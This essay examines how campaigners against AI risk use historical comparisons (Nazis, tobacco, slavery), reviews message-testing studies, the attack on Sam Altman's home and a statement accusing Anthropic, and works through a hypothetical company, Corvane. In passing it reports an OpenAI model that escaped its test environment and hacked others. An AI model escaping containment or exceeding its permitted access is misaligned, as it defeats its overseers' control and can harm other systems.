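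One exchange can't show how AI staff react in general. But the comparison to Eichmann offended someone who takes the risks seriously and works on reducing them inside a leading company, and campaigners have good reason to want him to listen. Another participant suggested comparing AI developers instead to Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe even when he saw evidence against it, or to Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb. Midgley seems a much better comparison than Eichmann, because the likeness is specific and doesn't rely on the history of a persecuted people.

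### Empire, eugenics and slavery

Other critics care more about present harms than about extinction. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that the companies take other people's writing and art, use cheap labour in places such as Kenya to clean their data, and justify this with a promise to benefit humanity. She says they do not practise the open violence of the old empires. Readers can check the remaining similarities against contracts, wages and court filings.

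The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the wish to build human-level AI descends from eugenics, through movements that hoped to improve or replace the human species. If they are right, that is a reason to examine what AI developers now believe, but it doesn't show that the developers want what the eugenicists wanted. The Nazis campaigned against smoking, and that doesn't discredit a modern campaign against it.

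Some advocates for the welfare of AI systems compare those systems to slaves, because companies own them, sell their work and can delete them. This premise is even more contested than the one behind the animal comparison, because few people doubt that hens can suffer, but nobody knows whether a language model can. In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued the opposite in "Robots Should Be Slaves", by which she meant that people should build machines to which they owe nothing. She later said she had realised that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

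Campaigners against AI risk have a particular reason to be careful with comparisons to slavery. They want companies to monitor AI systems, confine them and be able to shut them down. Anyone who thinks the systems are like slaves may see those precautions as part of their enslavement.

### A future harm that its makers predict

The worst harm that people fear from AI has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will. Most people distinguish creating even a terrible risk from committing murder, as with Trident. AI companies also need people to survive and pay them, so the catastrophe would ruin their plans. The fair charge against them is therefore recklessness, as it was for coal.

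Unlike most coal companies, some AI developers describe the danger themselves. Soares relied on this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written in November 2026 under his online name, So8res (2026). He says that the people who run AI companies often admit to a considerable risk that superintelligent machines would wipe out humanity. They defend building such machines by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares says he isn't sure what is right in those circumstances, but argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything possible to change them.

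Defenders of the British slave trade made a similar excuse. The retort about the highway robber was a good answer to them because a kinder slave ship still carried slaves. It has less force against a developer who actually makes a catastrophe less likely. Historical comparisons can't settle whether any developer does, because that is a factual question about AI.

AI developers' openness about the risks helps their critics in one respect. A cigarette maker could claim to doubt that smoking killed people, but a developer who publicly says there is a serious chance of disaster and keeps building can't plead ignorance, and critics can quote the statement without waiting for a leak.

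### Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have recently begun to measure how people respond to warnings about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, did worst in every demographic group.

The order of the points in a message may also matter. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious measured how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages on AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. The sequence began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped from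 its test environment and hacked others, and finally turned to future dangers. Focus groups can suggest a good message, but they can't show how much it would change opinion in the country.

A longer warning does seem able to change people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed people in the United States before and after they read about AI, and analysed 815 responses. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it made little or no difference. A separate group of 97 read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms, and their views shifted substantially.

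This group read a long warning that included a brief claim that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". This is the closest any of these studies came to testing a historical comparison. But nobody read the same warning without that claim, so we can't tell whether it had any effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who completed the same survey before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who go to a book talk are not typical, and Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote the study. Unlike a slogan, the event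 also included a two-sided conversation and questions from the audience.

These results are compatible. A long argument can convince people who sit through it that AI might kill everyone, while a short message about extinction does less to make people act than one about jobs. If so, an atrocity comparison is at a disadvantage because it usually depends on the extinction claim, while a tobacco comparison can be about harm to children instead.

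### Who is to blame for the attack on Sam Altman's home?

Early on 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that, according to court documents, he referred to "our impending extinction".

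Some supporters of the industry blamed people who predict that AI will cause human extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also complained about irresponsible talk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, said that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence.

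The evidence for this comes largely from what Moreno-Gama wrote online. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he posted 34 messages over about two years on a public server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on a forum run by another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group said yes, and he stopped posting there. PauseAI's moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message, according to The Decoder (2026).

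This is good evidence that he feared extinction and spent time among people who predicted it. It doesn't show that he would have stayed peaceful if they had made the same prediction more calmly. His state of mind may matter too. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged at a court hearing in July. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism against technology at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. Gizmodo pointed out that AI executives had themselves told Congress how frightening the technology was.

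In another case, in November 2025, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. In Indianapolis someone fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The note did not mention extinction. In April Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported that there was no clear trend of violence related to AI.

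The accusers blamed forecasts of extinction, not comparisons to slavery or the Holocaust, but atrocity comparisons could be more dangerous. A forecast leaves open what anyone should do about the people at the companies, whereas a comparison to leading Nazis partly implies what to do. Germans honour the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. A speaker who likens an executive to a leading Nazi may not want anyone to conclude that killing the executive would be justified, but can't be sure that nobody in a large audience will.

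### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a much harsher statement than its one-sentence statement of 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, even though the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

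The statement contains no historical comparison, although its main accusation, that a company says one thing and does another, is close to the one against Exxon, and a comparison to tobacco would have been easy to make. It relies instead on specific charges. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety pointed to Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Readers can compare the old and new policies and judge whether the change was reckless.

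People who rarely agree about AI signed it. Soares and Miller did, and so did Torres, a fierce critic of the movement that worries about extinction. Other signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Bill McKibben, whose figures Hayes used in his essay on abolition. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything". About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

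This shows that severe criticism of a named company can attract a broad coalition without an atrocity comparison. We can't tell whether omitting the comparison made the coalition broad, because nobody circulated a version that mentioned Eichmann. Some people may have signed because they dislike Anthropic for other reasons, including commercial ones. Still, Verdon, who wants AI built faster, would probably not have signed a text that likened building it to genocide.

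Anthropic's first sale of shares went ahead despite the signatures on the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that it raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount ever in a first sale of shares. Investors had only a day to read the statement, and a comparison to the Nazis would probably not have changed their estimates of Anthropic's profits. The sale therefore does not prove that the statement was too mild, though a campaigner who thinks that only moral outrage can stop such a company might conclude that it does.

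### One warning in three versions

Suppose an invented company, Corvane, is about to release a new model. Its testers run 50 trials, and in four of them the model gives a beginner working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. They write a report advising against release. Corvane releases the model a week later and tells customers that its tests found no serious hazards. Then someone leaks the report.

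A campaigner could state this plainly: "Corvane's own testers found that this model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and advised against releasing it. Corvane released it and told customers it had found no serious hazards. The company should withdraw the model until outside experts have tested it."

She could add a tobacco comparison by putting one sentence in front: "Cigarette makers knew that their product killed people and told the public that nobody had proved it." An atrocity comparison might read: "Corvane's engineers say they are only doing their jobs, as did the officials who scheduled the trains to Auschwitz."

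| | Atrocity comparison | Tobacco comparison | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness claimed | Routine work that serves mass killing | Knowing of a harm and denying it | None |
| Supporting documents | The report shows a known risk, but no wish to kill | The report and the message to customers | The report and the message to customers |
| Perpetrators | Every engineer at Corvane | Those who knew of the report and misled customers | Those who released the model and misled customers |
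| Whose history | That of the Nazis' victims | That of smokers and the industry that deceived them | Nobody's |

The plain statement should work about as well with the general public as the tobacco comparison. In the experiments on foreign crises, a president's analogies raised support for his decision by 7.4 points on average, but citing experts seemed to work about as well as citing Munich. The plain statement already cites Corvane's own experts. The tobacco sentence might help persuade people who know little about AI, since precedents seem to have more influence when the subject is unfamiliar. The atrocity comparison has the weakest evidence behind it. Likening the violence in Congo to the Holocaust hardly changed Americans' views, even though both were mass killings.

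AI staff are few, but they matter to the campaigner in this example, who has a case only if one of them leaks the report, as a paralegal once leaked tobacco documents. By using the atrocity comparison, the campaigner accuses even the testers who advised against release, and may make the next tester less willing to call. Insiders also describe the problem in plain words. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning because the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to Fortune (2026).

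Robert Aldridge, who resigned over Trident, is the best counterexample. But he drew the conclusion himself after listening to a detailed legal argument, rather than being called a Nazi by a stranger.

Possible allies would probably accept either the plain statement or the tobacco comparison, but some would refuse the atrocity comparison. Like the coalition that Heartland lost, the coalition against Anthropic has members who share one aim and disagree about much else. A campaigner who needs the support of a church, a trade union or a Republican senator should expect each to ask whether they can defend every sentence of the campaign's message.

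The atrocity comparison carries extra risks with a German audience. German courts stopped PETA's posters, but a ban on a sentence about Corvane seems less likely because, unlike the posters, it would include no photographs and would concern human victims. Hallam's case suggests that publishers and partner groups may be less tolerant than judges, although he had belittled the Holocaust and the campaigner would not. There is no good evidence that ordinary Germans would react worse than Americans.

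German-language coverage of the Anthropic statement suggests that a plain accusation can make headlines without a historical comparison. Seyfferth's *Prominente Koalition* (2026), on a German technology site, led with the prominent people who had called Anthropic unsafe. In Switzerland, Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) presented the statement as a warning from leading figures in AI. Both headlines were about the accusation and the people making it, whereas a reference to Auschwitz would probably have become the headline itself.

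The example also depends on Corvane's lie. If the company had published the testers' report before releasing the model, as a developer that prides itself on openness might, the tobacco comparison would fail. The campaigner could still use the plain statement after deleting the words about customers, because the model would be just as dangerous. She could use the atrocity comparison unchanged, since it doesn't depend on what Corvane told anyone.
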